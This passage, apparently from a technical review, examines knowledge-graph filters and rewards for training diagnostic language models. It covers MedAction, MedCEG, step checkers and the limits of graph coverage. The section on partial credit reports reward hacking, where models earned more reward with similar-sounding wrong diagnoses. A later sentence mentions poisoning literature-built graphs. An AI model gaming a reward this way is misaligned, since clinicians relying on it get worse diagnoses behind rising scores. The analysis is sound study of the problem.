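Most of MediPhi's score came from diagnoses other than bronchiectasis, though. The reference list also included bronchitis, tuberculosis, lung cancer and fluid in the lungs. Expanding both lists by hand gives 13 items for the reference and 15 for MediPhi, with eight in common. Only two of the eight, the respiratory chapter and the block J40–J47, contain bronchiectasis. The other six come from bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer.

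This matters for a filter like MedAction's, which has only the final diagnosis to compare against. If bronchiectasis were the only reference, GPT-4o would score 0.32 and MediPhi 0.22, which reverses the result. Hierarchical scoring can favour a list without the correct disease when it can be compared with a good reference list, but case reports don't always provide one.

The score also depends on matching each diagnosis to the right code. Lim and colleagues' program runs a similarity search and then has GPT-4o choose from the results. It matched 93.1% of 101 diagnoses correctly, compared with 71.3% for the search alone. They argue that the remaining errors hardly matter because the codes were right one level up in the hierarchy. But one error matched "transient fatigue" to a code for fatigue from heat, which is in a different chapter from the correct one.

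### How models exploit partial credit

Partial credit is riskier as a training reward than as a test score, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns points. Hsu and colleagues, for example, rewarded medical tests and diagnoses for being worded like the right answers. The model began choosing similar-sounding tests and wrong diseases in the right organ system, so the reward rose but the diagnoses didn't improve.

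A wrong diagnosis can have a name very close to the right one. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models give in when a patient insists on a wrong diagnosis. It counted two names as the same disease if their similarity was above 0.85 according to CODER, an embedding model trained on medical synonyms. At least one wrong answer option was that similar to the correct answer in 26.4% of cases from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult case reports, and in 12.5% of those from MedQA. A reward equal to the similarity would give those wrong answers more than 85% of full credit.

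An ICD-10 scale would avoid the problem with names but could still reward safe guesses. Suppose a model that tries to name the exact disease is right 35% of the time and otherwise names a disease in a different chapter. It would average 0.35 on Guo and colleagues' scale. If it instead named a common disease that was always in the right block but never correct, it would average 0.4, so training on that score would favour the safe guess.

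A guess earns less when credit depends on evidence. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each diagnosis a credit between 0 and 1, based on its match to standard disease concepts and a language model's judgment. In cases with medical images, it then reduces the credit if the diagnosing model hasn't obtained all the specialists' reports on the images. With none of the reports, a correct diagnosis earns only a tenth of the full credit.

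Hsu and colleagues make the reward for the final diagnosis all or nothing, so a wrong disease gets no diagnosis reward, however close it is to the correct one in the graph. They use DTC only to decide whether a test that appears in the case report gets credit.

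## Whether filtered training makes better diagnostic models

Filtering training data with a graph is worthwhile only if the resulting model diagnoses better than one trained on data selected by a simpler method. Hsu and colleagues report a large improvement after training on MedAction's data, but their control experiments suggest that the graph filter accounts for only a small part of it.

### How MedAction produces its examples

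The training data come from 2,896 case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles. A language model extracts from each report what a doctor would know at the start, the documented tests and their results. The reports document 15,672 tests, about five per case. The simulated hospital uses this material to respond to test orders.

Baichuan-M3 and GPT-5.4-mini worked through the cases, taking at most eight turns per case. Hsu and colleagues also restarted some attempts partway through so that a model could take a different course from the same evidence. The DTC and RAC checks removed failed paths and weak turns, leaving 32,681 training examples, about 11 per case. Hsu and colleagues used these to fine-tune II-Medical-8B, an open medical model with 8 billion parameters.

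The MedAction paper also tests a simpler source of training examples. A language model reconstructed an ideal workup from each case report, with every test returning a useful result and no false leads. Training on these ideal paths alone worked no better than prompting the original model to use the same format. The trained model learned the format but got stuck when the simulated hospital didn't have a test. Much of MedAction's benefit therefore depends on having capable models work through the cases with incomplete information, regardless of how the results are filtered afterwards.

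### Accuracy before and after training

The table gives the share of cases each model diagnosed correctly, as judged by GPT-4o. MedAction-300-Hard is the paper's set of 300 rare-disease cases.

| Model | MedR-Bench | MedAction-300-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| II-Medical-8B, before training | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| II-Medical-8B, after training | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Baichuan-M3 (235 billion parameters) | 0.69 | 0.66 |
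| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The small model gained 23 percentage points on both sets and overtook Baichuan-M3, one of the two models whose paths it had learned from. It remained well behind GPT-5.4, especially on the rare diseases.

After training, the share of documented tests that the model ordered on MedR-Bench rose from 0.36 to 0.58, while the share of its orders that matched a documented test fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Before training, it had ordered too few tests. These figures measure agreement with the case report, so a sensible test that the original doctors didn't perform counts as a mistake.

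The size of the gain depends on the format the model works in. In their later experiments, Hsu and colleagues allowed only one test per turn and asked for shorter answers. Training the same base model on the same 32,681 examples then raised its score from 0.51 to 0.64, a gain of 13 points, compared with 23 in the earlier set-up. They warn against comparing the two set-ups directly, but the difference suggests that part of the larger gain came from the format.

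### What a clinician thought of the workups

Hsu and colleagues also had an experienced clinician grade 300 diagnostic paths, one from each of three models for each of 100 cases from the harder set. The clinician didn't know which model had produced which path.

| Clinician's grade, % | Before training | o3-mini | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 44 | 59 | 66 |
| Appropriate tests | 39.9 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
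| Redundant tests | 49.1 | 35.8 | 18.4 |
| Safe tests | 89.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Good order of tests | 22 | 36 | 49 |

The fall in redundant tests is probably the most useful result for a hospital, and it doesn't depend on matching the case report. The improvement over the untrained model is too large to be chance, but the lead over o3-mini in correct diagnoses is only seven cases out of 100, which could be due to chance. Even after training, the model ordered its tests in a good sequence in only about half of the cases.

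Only one clinician graded the diagnoses, so it is unknown how closely another doctor would have agreed. GPT-4o agreed with the clinician on 91% of diagnoses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but it scored each model three or four points higher than the clinician did. The accuracies in the earlier table are therefore probably slightly too high, though their ranking of the models is likely correct.

The clinician saw no paths from a model trained on data that Hsu and colleagues had filtered only by outcome, so the study supports MedAction's training as a whole but can't show what the graph contributed.

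### The graph filter's share

A controlled experiment by Hsu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the filter's effect. They fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's general open model Qwen3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, each on three kinds of data, and then applied reinforcement learning. In the first kind, a whole path is one training example, while in the other two each turn is a separate example. The table gives accuracy on MedR-Bench.

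| Filter and format | 9B, fine-tuned | 9B, then reinforcement learning | 27B, fine-tuned | 27B, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, whole paths | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Outcome-only, single turns | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| DTC and RAC, single turns | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The last two rows differ only in the filter. The graph filter raises the smaller model's score by 6 points after fine-tuning and by 5 after reinforcement learning. It raises the larger model's score by 2 points at both stages.

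The gains from the graph filter are small compared with those from training as a whole. The 9B model rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with the graph filter and to 0.64 with the outcome-only filter. The 27B model rose from 0.46 to 0.77 with the graph filter and to 0.75 without it. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning took the 27B model to 0.72.

The 2-point gap at 27B is also within the noise. The final model's standard deviation over three runs is 0.024. If each figure in the table averages three runs with that spread, the standard error of the difference between two figures is about 0.02, as large as the gap. The 5-point gap at 9B would be about two and a half standard errors, which is more convincing, although the spread for that model is not reported.

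The true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard deviation across the three runs. The untrained 27B model had a standard deviation of 0.025, about the same as the trained one, so the runs were probably repeated tests of one model rather than separate rounds of training. Retraining with a different random seed could change the result by more than 0.025.

### The same number of examples

An outcome-only filter discards more paths, so models trained on the remaining paths might do worse simply because they have less to learn from. To account for this, Hsu and colleagues trained II-Medical-8B on five amounts of data, from 1,000 to 32,000 examples, using no filter, the outcome-only filter and the graph filter at each size. The graph filter gave the best accuracy at every size, and its lead was largest when data were scarce. Without a filter, accuracy dipped at 10,000 examples before recovering.

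The paper concludes that the filter removes harmful examples and doesn't just select easier cases. Using training sets of equal size doesn't establish this, because the mix of cases can still differ. An outcome-only set contains only cases that a model solved, while the graph-filtered set also contains the opening steps of attempts at harder cases. Exposure to those harder cases could alone explain the advantage.

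Hsu and colleagues compare their filter with outcome-only filtering and with no filter, but not with a control that keeps the opening turns of failed paths and cuts them at a random point. That control would help to separate these explanations. If a model trained on the randomly cut paths did as well, the benefit would come from keeping early turns, and the graph would be unnecessary. If it did worse, the graph distances would be helping to choose where to cut.

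Their other results are consistent with both explanations. Outcome-only filtering raised diagnostic accuracy but barely improved the choice of tests, while the graph filter improved both and helped most with tests. Early turns consist largely of choosing tests, so a model trained on more of these turns should get better at it. On 100 held-out cases, the model trained on graph-filtered data also ended closest to the correct disease in PrimeKG, but DTC had already selected its training examples by that distance.

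### Graph distance as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward for the final diagnosis alone doesn't distinguish useful tests from useless ones. Adding a reward for overlap between the tests a model orders and those in the case report can also give credit for redundant tests, or tests that served only to manage treatment, because a case report may include them.

Hsu and colleagues therefore give credit for a documented test only if the leading diagnosis doesn't move further from the correct one after the result. They call this a DTC-gated reward:

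$$\delta_t=DTC_t-DTC_{t+1},\qquad \tilde A=\{a_t\in A:\delta_t\ge 0\}$$

$$R_{test}=\frac{|\tilde A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

- $a_t$ is the test that the model orders in turn $t$, and $A$ is the set of all the tests it orders.
- $M$ is the set of tests in the case report.
- $\delta_t$ is the number of hops by which the leading diagnosis gets closer to the correct one after the result. It is negative if the diagnosis moves away.
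- $\tilde A$ is the set of tests after which the diagnosis stayed as close or got closer.

The whole attempt then earns

$$R=R_{diag}+\min(R_{test},0.4)-0.02\,P_{rep}+0.1\,R_{format}$$

where $R_{diag}$ is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, $P_{rep}$ measures how much the model repeats tests under different names, and $R_{format}$ rewards output that a program can read. The cap of 0.4 keeps the tests from outweighing the diagnosis.

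Suppose the report on the woman with the cough documents five tests, including a chest X-ray and a CT scan. The model starts with asthma, two hops from bronchiectasis. It orders the X-ray, misreads it and switches to heart failure, four hops away. It then orders a thyroid test, which isn't in the report, and finally the CT scan, after which it diagnoses bronchiectasis. Two of its three tests are documented, and the two lists contain six different tests, so a plain overlap reward would be 2/6, or 0.33. The DTC-gated reward is 1/6, or 0.17, because the X-ray gets no credit, even though it was a sensible test and the model's mistake was in reading it.

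Hsu and colleagues trained the 27B model with each reward and with none for tests:

| Reward for tests | MedR-Bench | MedAction-300-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Overlap with the case report | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| DTC-gated | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Most of the benefit comes from rewarding documented tests, with or without the graph. Using the graph adds 2 points on one set, which is again within the noise, and nothing on the other.

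The bigger difference was in how the diagnosis changed from turn to turn. With the overlap reward, 15.2% of tests preceded a move away from the correct disease, compared with 4.6% with the DTC-gated reward. However, the DTC-gated reward gives no credit for those moves, so the drop shows that training worked as designed but isn't independent evidence of better reasoning.

The fall is less impressive in light of the other figures. The share of tests after which the model got closer to the correct disease hardly changed, at 34.7% with the overlap reward and 35.1% with the DTC-gated one. The share with no change in distance rose from about 50% to about 60%. The model mostly learned to stay at the same distance from the correct disease instead of moving away. That may be appropriate caution, or it may be the tendency to stick to a first diagnosis that MedAction is supposed to correct. A model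 that wrongly diagnoses asthma in the first turn and never changes its answer still gets credit for every documented test it orders, although it loses the larger reward for a correct diagnosis.

Comparing test costs doesn't depend on graph distance. On 100 of the harder cases, the 27B model ordered tests costing about $1,011 per case at US Medicare prices, compared with $1,162 for o3-mini, and it was right more often (0.70 against 0.62). But no matching figure is available for a model trained with the overlap reward, so the saving can't be attributed to the graph.

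### Rewarding coverage of a reference graph

MedAction's reward measures only how far apart two diseases are. *MedCEG* describes a reward for the written reasoning itself, which a program compares with a small graph made for each case. The program doesn't take this graph from a medical database. It makes one in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers a hard medical question and writes out its reasoning. The program allows up to four attempts and keeps the first with a correct answer.
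2. Three other models extract triples from the reasoning, and the program keeps those that at least two of them found.
3. A model picks the node closest in meaning to the correct answer. The program traces the links back from there and drops everything that doesn't lead to it.
4. The program removes shortcuts. If the graph leads from A to B to C, it deletes any direct link from A to C.

The result is a record of how Gemini explained a correct answer. If Gemini reached that answer through a false claim, the claim can become part of the standard. Agreement between the three models makes it more likely that Gemini wrote the claim, but not that the claim is true. The extraction prompt also includes an instruction to add essential steps that the text only implies, such as a biopsy. The MedCEG team compared 1,000 explanations with the papers behind the cases and found that the explanations contained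 82% of the papers' key evidence. That check would not reveal false claims that Gemini had added.

The training program extracts a second graph from the model's own reasoning and compares the two:

$$R_{node}=\frac{1}{|V^*|}\sum_{u\in V^*}\max_{v\in\tilde V}\mathrm{sim}(u,v)$$

$$R_{struct}=\frac{|G^*\cap\tilde G|}{|G^*|},\qquad R_{chain}=\frac{|C_{max}|}{|G^*|}$$

- $V^*$ is the set of concepts in the reference graph, and $\tilde V$ is the set in the model's reasoning. For each reference concept $u$, the program finds the most similar concept $v$ in the reasoning.
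- $G^*$ and $\tilde G$ are the two sets of triples. The program counts triples as the same if their terms and relation are similar enough.
- $C_{max}$ is the largest group of matched reference triples that connect to each other.

The reasoning reward weights the three scores at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It makes up 30% of the total reward, while a correct answer accounts for 60% and the format for 10%.

Suppose the reference for the woman with the cough has four links: from repeated chest infections to airway damage, from airway damage to thick airway walls, from thick airway walls to a CT scan, and from the CT scan to bronchiectasis. A trace contains all but the second link. It mentions all five concepts, so node coverage is 1. Three of the four triples match, which gives a score of 0.75, but only two of those are connected, which gives 0.5. The reasoning reward is 0.5 + 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.825.

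If the model also wrongly claims that a rash suggests bronchiectasis and that propranolol treats asthma, the reward is still 0.825. All three formulas measure recall, the share of the reference that appears in the trace, so extra claims can never lower the score. They may even raise it, because each added concept might resemble something in the reference. On the second score, the model loses points only for leaving out a correct link, although the paper describes this score as a penalty for linking concepts incorrectly.

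Dividing by the number of claims in the trace would change that, but it would penalize true claims that Gemini didn't generate, including those on another valid route to the diagnosis. It might be better to check only the extra claims, using a general graph and a score such as FAITH's.

### What the MedCEG reward added

MedCEG fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on explanations that a model had rewritten to follow the case graphs, and then used reinforcement learning with the reward. The first average below covers three benchmarks similar to the training data, and the second covers three others.

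| Stage | Similar benchmarks, % | Other benchmarks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 53.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 64.5 |

These are plain averages of the published scores. The paper reports higher averages than these for its own model on the similar benchmarks, such as 58.6% at the end, but its averages for the other models match their scores.

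Fine-tuning supplied most of the gain, and reinforcement learning added 3.7 and 2.6 points. Without the reasoning reward, reinforcement learning barely improved on fine-tuning, so most of that added gain seems to come from the graph. Removing the chain score alone lowered performance by 2.0 points on the similar benchmarks and 1.3 on the others, more than removing either of the other two scores. Rewarding the model for covering the larger graph, as it stood before the third and fourth steps trimmed it, made performance collapse. The developers think too many demands may leave the model too little room to explore.

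Accuracy is weak evidence that the reasoning improved, so the developers sampled 2,000 correct answers from each of five models and had three language models grade the reasoning on logic, factual accuracy and three other qualities. MedCEG scored 8.64 and the next best model 7.89. Rewarding only correct answers can miss weak logic. AlphaMed, which was trained that way, matched MedCEG's 75.4% on MedQA but scored only 0.98 out of 2 for logic.

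MedCEG also did best on factual accuracy, so it shows no sign of having learned to pad its reasoning with false claims. Human experts also graded 500 of the answers, and 73.6% of the automatic scores were within half a point of theirs. But the five models had different training data, and the developers don't report reasoning grades for a version of MedCEG trained without the reasoning reward, so the higher grades could come from the fine-tuning examples. It is also unclear which model was the third grader. The main text lists GPT-5, but the appendix lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the original explanations.

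### Graph paths in the writing, answers in the filter

*MedReason* uses graph paths earlier, to guide GPT-4o as it writes the explanations. Its filter, which checks only whether an explanation leads to the right answer, reduced about 45,000 explanations to 32,682. No program checks the finished steps against PrimeKG, so an explanation with a false step passes if it still leads to the right answer.

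MedReason trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without this filter. The filter raised average accuracy from 53.9% to 55.0%, but accuracy on MedXpert, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 17.8% to 16.4%. This result is evidence about checking answers, and the effect is about as small as that of MedAction's filter on the 27B model.

The effect of the graph itself is harder to isolate. The team compared its data with an earlier set of explanations that GPT-4o had written without a graph for HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.2% after training on MedReason and 49.9% after training on the earlier set. Mistral-7B, another open model, averaged 44.7% and 42.1%. Doctors from seven specialties compared pairs of explanations for more than 25 questions per specialty and generally preferred MedReason's. But the gain could come from the graph paths, from MedReason's larger number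 of examples (about 32,700, compared with about 20,000) or from its having some different questions.

### Step checkers without a graph

A language model can also learn to score each reasoning step directly, which makes it a process reward model. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of such models with 6,500 medical questions. Each question has one sound chain of reasoning and one with planted errors, and 86 physicians helped review the material.

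The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising sound ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models that received only a prompt, at 75.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on similar examples reached 86.6%. It caught 75.7% of the wrong steps and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the sound chains. Its advantage comes partly from training on the same kinds of planted error as the test contains. Without physician review, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% instead of 2.1% over three training runs.

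Even the trained checker often missed omissions in a reasoning chain. It found 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 53.4% of errors where a necessary earlier step was missing and 68.8% of those involving a missed safety check. A graph filter that looks up claims would also miss omissions, because an omitted step leaves no triple to look up. MedCEG's reward can detect an omission if the reference contains the missing step, but it is weak at detecting false additions, which a claim checker can catch.

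Good error detection didn't lead to much better answers. Zheng and colleagues had three models answer each exam question 64 times and used the trained checker's scores to weight the votes. This raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote. When they instead took the highest-scoring answer, accuracy was lower than with the plain vote in five of six tests.

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with Med-TIV. This checker searches medical textbooks and article abstracts, several times if necessary, before judging a trace. It was trained on 20,000 traces, each labelled only correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, answered 61.0% of MedQA questions correctly with one attempt and 66.4% with a majority vote over up to 32 attempts. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when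 Med-TIV removed the traces it judged wrong before the vote.

The benefit nearly disappeared with the stronger Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 75.3% with a plain vote and 76.0% with Med-TIV. The medical texts also contributed little. In a separate comparison on MedQA, a checker trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B to 69.6%, and adding search brought it to 70.5%. Training the checker mattered far more than giving it a source of facts, which is a reason to doubt that a graph would add much to a well-trained one.

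Developers can also use step scores in training. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, did this for questions without known answers. They used Med-PRM, an existing checker that compares reasoning steps with retrieved medical texts. The model answers each question many times, and Med-PRM rates each reasoning trace by its weakest step. The answer with the most support, weighted by these ratings, becomes the target for further training. MedQA accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 69.8% when a plain majority vote set the target. But most of the MedQA scores fit a test of only 126 questions, so the difference would be four questions. Med-PRM also picked the final answers for the 73.0% result. With a majority vote instead, the model got 68.3%, so the training had not clearly improved the model itself.

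### No head-to-head test

None of these papers compares a graph check with a graph-free step checker on the same traces. Zhang and colleagues compared Med-TIV with two other checkers that don't use a graph, and the MedPRMBench results include no graph-based checker. *MedCEG* comes closest, because it reports results for models trained from the same Llama base with each kind of method. HuatuoGPT-o1, which the paper describes as trained with a process reward model, averaged 48.3% on the similar benchmarks and 62.4% on the others, against MedCEG's 56.9% and 64.5%. But the two had different training data, and MedCEG was already ahead on the similar benchmarks after fine-tuning, before training with its graph reward began.

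A direct test would be fairly simple to set up with MedAction's data. Researchers could filter the same pool of paths separately by outcome, by graph distance, with a trained step checker and at random, keeping the same number of examples each time. They would then train the same model several times on each set, to distinguish a two-point difference from chance. Doctors would grade the models' workups without knowing which filter was used.

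## Sound steps the graph rejects and false ones it accepts

Even when a program extracts every claim and matches it to the graph correctly, the check can give a wrong verdict. It rejects a sound step if the graph lacks the fact behind it, and accepts a false step if the graph happens to connect the two things the step mentions. Adding links to the graph makes the check reject fewer sound steps but accept more false ones.

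### A correct inference that fails

Suppose the woman with the cough also has thick yellow nails and swollen legs. The model writes that these findings, together with her bronchiectasis, suggest yellow nail syndrome, a rare disorder of the nails, lungs and lymph drainage. The inference is good, but suppose the graph links the syndrome only to the general node "lung disease".

The claim "bronchiectasis, symptom of, yellow nail syndrome" then does badly with each of these methods:

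- The look-up screen by Alber and colleagues finds no such triple and treats the claim as false.
- LogosKG with a one-hop limit deletes the diagnosis, because the path through "lung disease" has two hops.
- FAITH scores that two-hop path. If its labels and middle node resemble those in the earlier rash example, the claim gets 0.13, the same as the false claim that a rash is a symptom of bronchiectasis.

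Adding the missing links would help but wouldn't capture the whole inference. Swollen legs are a sign of heart failure far more often than of yellow nail syndrome, and most people with bronchiectasis don't have the syndrome. The combination of findings makes the diagnosis likely, and a program that checks one triple at a time can't measure that.

### What a missing link means

The closed-world assumption treats everything absent from a database as false. It works for a hospital's list of occupied beds, which is complete. A link missing from a medical graph is stronger evidence that a claim is false when the graph contains more of the true claims.

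Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true and the graph contains no false ones. If the graph contains a share $c$ of the true claims, the probability that a missing claim is true is

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{missing})=\frac{0.9(1-c)}{0.9(1-c)+0.1}$$

Alber and colleagues found only about 11% of their true test relations in the UMLS. If $c$, the share of true relations a graph contains, is 0.11, a step with no link in the graph still has an 89% probability of being true, so the missing link barely changes the estimate. If $c$ is 0.95, the probability falls to 31%, and the missing link is a good reason to doubt the step. Within the same graph, $c$ can be near 0.95 for asthma and near 0.11 for yellow nail syndrome.

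When a language model relies on the graph for its answer, one missing link can also reduce it to guessing. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, gave a model patient data and relations from PrimeKG and had it rank five possible answers to each question. It ranked the right answer first 57.5% of the time. When they deleted the one relation that held the answer, the model did no better than it had without the graph. In that test and others where they replaced or shuffled the relations, it ranked the right answer first between 18.5% and 29.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

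### Coverage and delay

The UMLS and MONDO cover rare diseases well by name. Orphanet, the rare-disease catalogue, listed 6,527 disorders in July 2025. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026) report in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* that 99.6% of them have an exact match in the UMLS and 94.9% in MONDO, but only 41.9% have one in MeSH, the vocabulary librarians use to index medical articles.

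Coverage can be lower within a specialty. *A health terminological system for inherited retinal diseases* compared a detailed list of eye disorders with five vocabularies. The UMLS contained 90.5% of the concepts, SNOMED CT 83.5% and ICD-11, the newest version of the WHO classification, 60.1%. About 2.5% of the concepts were in none of the five.

These figures are counts of names, and a name alone can't support a claim. A disease can have a UMLS identifier but almost no links to its symptoms, as with yellow nail syndrome.

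*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked a graph built from 2,011 article abstracts about three pairs of rare neuromuscular diseases against a checklist of clinical features. An automatic count found 60% of the items in the graph. The researchers estimate that only 5% to 10% were really missing, so much of the apparent gap probably came from failing to match different wordings. Most of the real gaps were in treatment details such as doses, which abstracts often leave out, but about one in six concerned diagnostic procedures.

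A filter built on PrimeKG can't confirm a correct reasoning step about a disease that has no node in the graph, and new diseases take time to get one. Orphanet accepts a disorder only after articles have described it in at least two unrelated people, or in two members of one family if the genetic cause is clear. It has added 123 disorders a year on average since 2020, and publishes them each July. PrimeKG's source data date from 2021, so it may lack many of the 611 disorders Orphanet added from 2022 to 2025, although some could have come in earlier from its other sources.

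### Facts that depend on the patient

Some claims are true for one patient and false for another, and a plain triple doesn't record which patients a claim applies to. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines. One guideline passage advises caution with diuretics for patients with high uric acid, but advises against them for patients with gout, which high uric acid can cause. A graph that merged the two groups under one "contraindication" link would reject a reasonable diuretic prescription for a patient with high uric acid who has never had gout.

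Whether a diagnostic step is sound can also depend on the patient's age. Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle disease, often weakens the heart, but usually not until the patient is between 10 and 18. Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMedKG* that PrimeKG's links don't record when a symptom appears. A program using PrimeKG would therefore support the claim that the disease has weakened a three-year-old's heart as strongly as it would for a teenager. ChronoMedKG adds ages and stages of disease, including onset ages for 6,250 diseases that had none in the three curated sources the researchers checked. However, only about a quarter of its triples include an age.

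A trace may also omit the condition that makes a treatment dangerous. Du and colleagues examined 28,582 stays in intensive care. In 29.9% of them, blood tests showed an organ problem that was missing from the recorded diagnoses, and the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. A program that checked only the recorded diagnoses would have missed these conflicts. To catch them, it would have needed to infer the condition from the test result before looking up the drug.

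### How little a short path proves

The UMLS graph that DR.KNOWS uses has about 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction*, an earlier paper on the system by Gao, Li and colleagues, reports that between 2 and 33,000 concepts can be reached within one hop, with a median of 368.

That median can't describe every concept in the graph, because 15 million relations give each concept fewer than seven links on average. It probably describes the terms found in patients' notes, such as "sepsis", which are better connected than most. Those are also the terms a diagnostic filter looks up.

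If each of the 368 neighbours had 368 neighbours of its own, one starting term would have about 135,000 two-hop paths and about 50 million three-hop paths, or 11 for every concept in the graph. The real numbers are lower, because many neighbours have few links and many paths lead to the same concept. But a single hub is enough to make short paths common. Any two neighbours of the concept with 33,000 neighbours are at most two hops apart, which makes about 544 million pairs. A two-hop limit would accept a claim about any of these pairs, even if the two concepts are unrelated.

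PrimeKG has fewer nodes but more links per node, about 63 on average. At that rate, about 250,000 three-hop paths would start from each node, nearly twice the number of nodes in the graph, so a three-hop path is weak evidence by itself.

A comparison with random pairs would help to test RAC's threshold and to choose any hop limit. Pairing each finding with diseases that a doctor might confuse would be even better, because a model rarely makes a completely random mistake.

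### Association, cause and harm

Many links record only that two things tend to occur together. Chronic bronchitis and lung cancer, for example, are associated partly because smoking causes both. An "associated with" link between them is accurate and gives a doctor reason to look for cancer in a patient with bronchitis. But it doesn't support a step claiming that the bronchitis caused the cancer or that treating one will prevent the other.

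An association is often enough for diagnosis, because a sign can be evidence of a disease without causing it. A filter could therefore accept "associated with" links for claims that a finding makes a disease more likely, and require a more specific label for claims about causes and treatments.

Ignoring link labels is especially risky for drugs. According to *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026), a drug in PrimeKG has on average about three times as many contraindication links as indication links. A program that only counts hops would therefore accept about three contraindicated uses for every indicated one.

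### Graphs that language models build

Developers increasingly use language models to extract triples from medical articles, because people can't read millions of them. A graph built this way and used as a filter may contain the same mistakes as the model it is supposed to check.

In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to build a graph of 156,275 nodes and 2,971,384 triples from about 10 million abstracts. A separate program marked the diseases, genes, chemicals and other items in each abstract. Qwen then classified the relations between them into 12 types. The most common type in the finished graph is "associate".

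Qwen read each abstract 50 times, and the share of readings that produced a triple became its confidence. The program discarded triples below 0.6. When another abstract produced the same triple, the program raised the confidence with this formula, where $s$ is the existing value and $s'$ the new one:

$$s_{new}=1-(1-s)(1-s')$$

Three abstracts at 0.6 bring the confidence to 0.94, which would be reasonable if their errors were independent. But the confidence rises just as fast if Qwen misreads a common phrase the same way each time, or if several articles repeat one mistaken claim.

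The graph also keeps only one relation for each pair of nodes, so it can't record both a drug's benefit and its harm for the same disease. For example, some drugs in propranolol's family, the beta-blockers, are a standard long-term treatment for heart failure, but starting one while a patient's heart failure is suddenly getting worse can be dangerous.

The MedKGent team had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 compare 83,438 triples with their abstracts to test the extraction. GPT-4.1 rated 85.4% as correct or likely correct, and DeepSeek-V3 88.1%. Two people with doctorates and training in both medicine and computer science checked 2,767 triples, and each accepted more than 86%. Using other models and human readers reduces the risk that Qwen's errors go unnoticed. The checks only tested whether the abstract supports the triple, so a claim that later research overturned could still pass. If the finished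 graph had the error rates the two models found, between 350,000 and 430,000 of its triples would be wrong.

Using several models to build a graph doesn't prevent errors either. Hu and colleagues had experts label 1,888 triples that three models had extracted from a new edition of the diabetes guidelines. The experts judged 859 of them wrong, including 82 that all three models had extracted. In 57 cases, a model had turned advice for certain patients into a general fact.

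*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* reports that the odds of finding a drug's known use in ordinary medical prose are more than twice those of finding a known contraindication. A graph built from such prose will probably lack many contraindications, and a language model trained on the same prose may lack them too. People can also deliberately corrupt graphs built from the literature. Yang, Xu and colleagues showed in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* that a single planted abstract can make such a graph favour a chosen drug.

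### When giving a model the graph doesn't help

In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested whether giving models facts from PrimeKG improved their answers to between 150 and 200 MedQA questions. In a simple version, a program found the nodes most similar to the question and gave the model their immediate links. In a second version, GPT-4.1 wrote queries to the graph and corrected those that failed. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

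| Model | No graph | Simple search | Written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

No result changed by more than 3.4 points, and the confidence intervals extend 4 to 7 points either way, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a pilot with eight questions, the graph had seemed to help weak models and harm strong ones, but this pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

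The researchers then invented drugs and diseases and put facts about them in a graph. Without the graph, the models answered 21% to 23% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing. With it, they answered 99% to 100% correctly. The researchers concluded that PrimeKG hadn't helped on MedQA because the models already knew its facts. The test with invented facts was easy, since a program without a language model also answered every question in a similar test by looking up the facts.

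Older models may have more to gain. In the MedKGent tests, facts from that graph raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MedQA from 59.9% to 68.3%.

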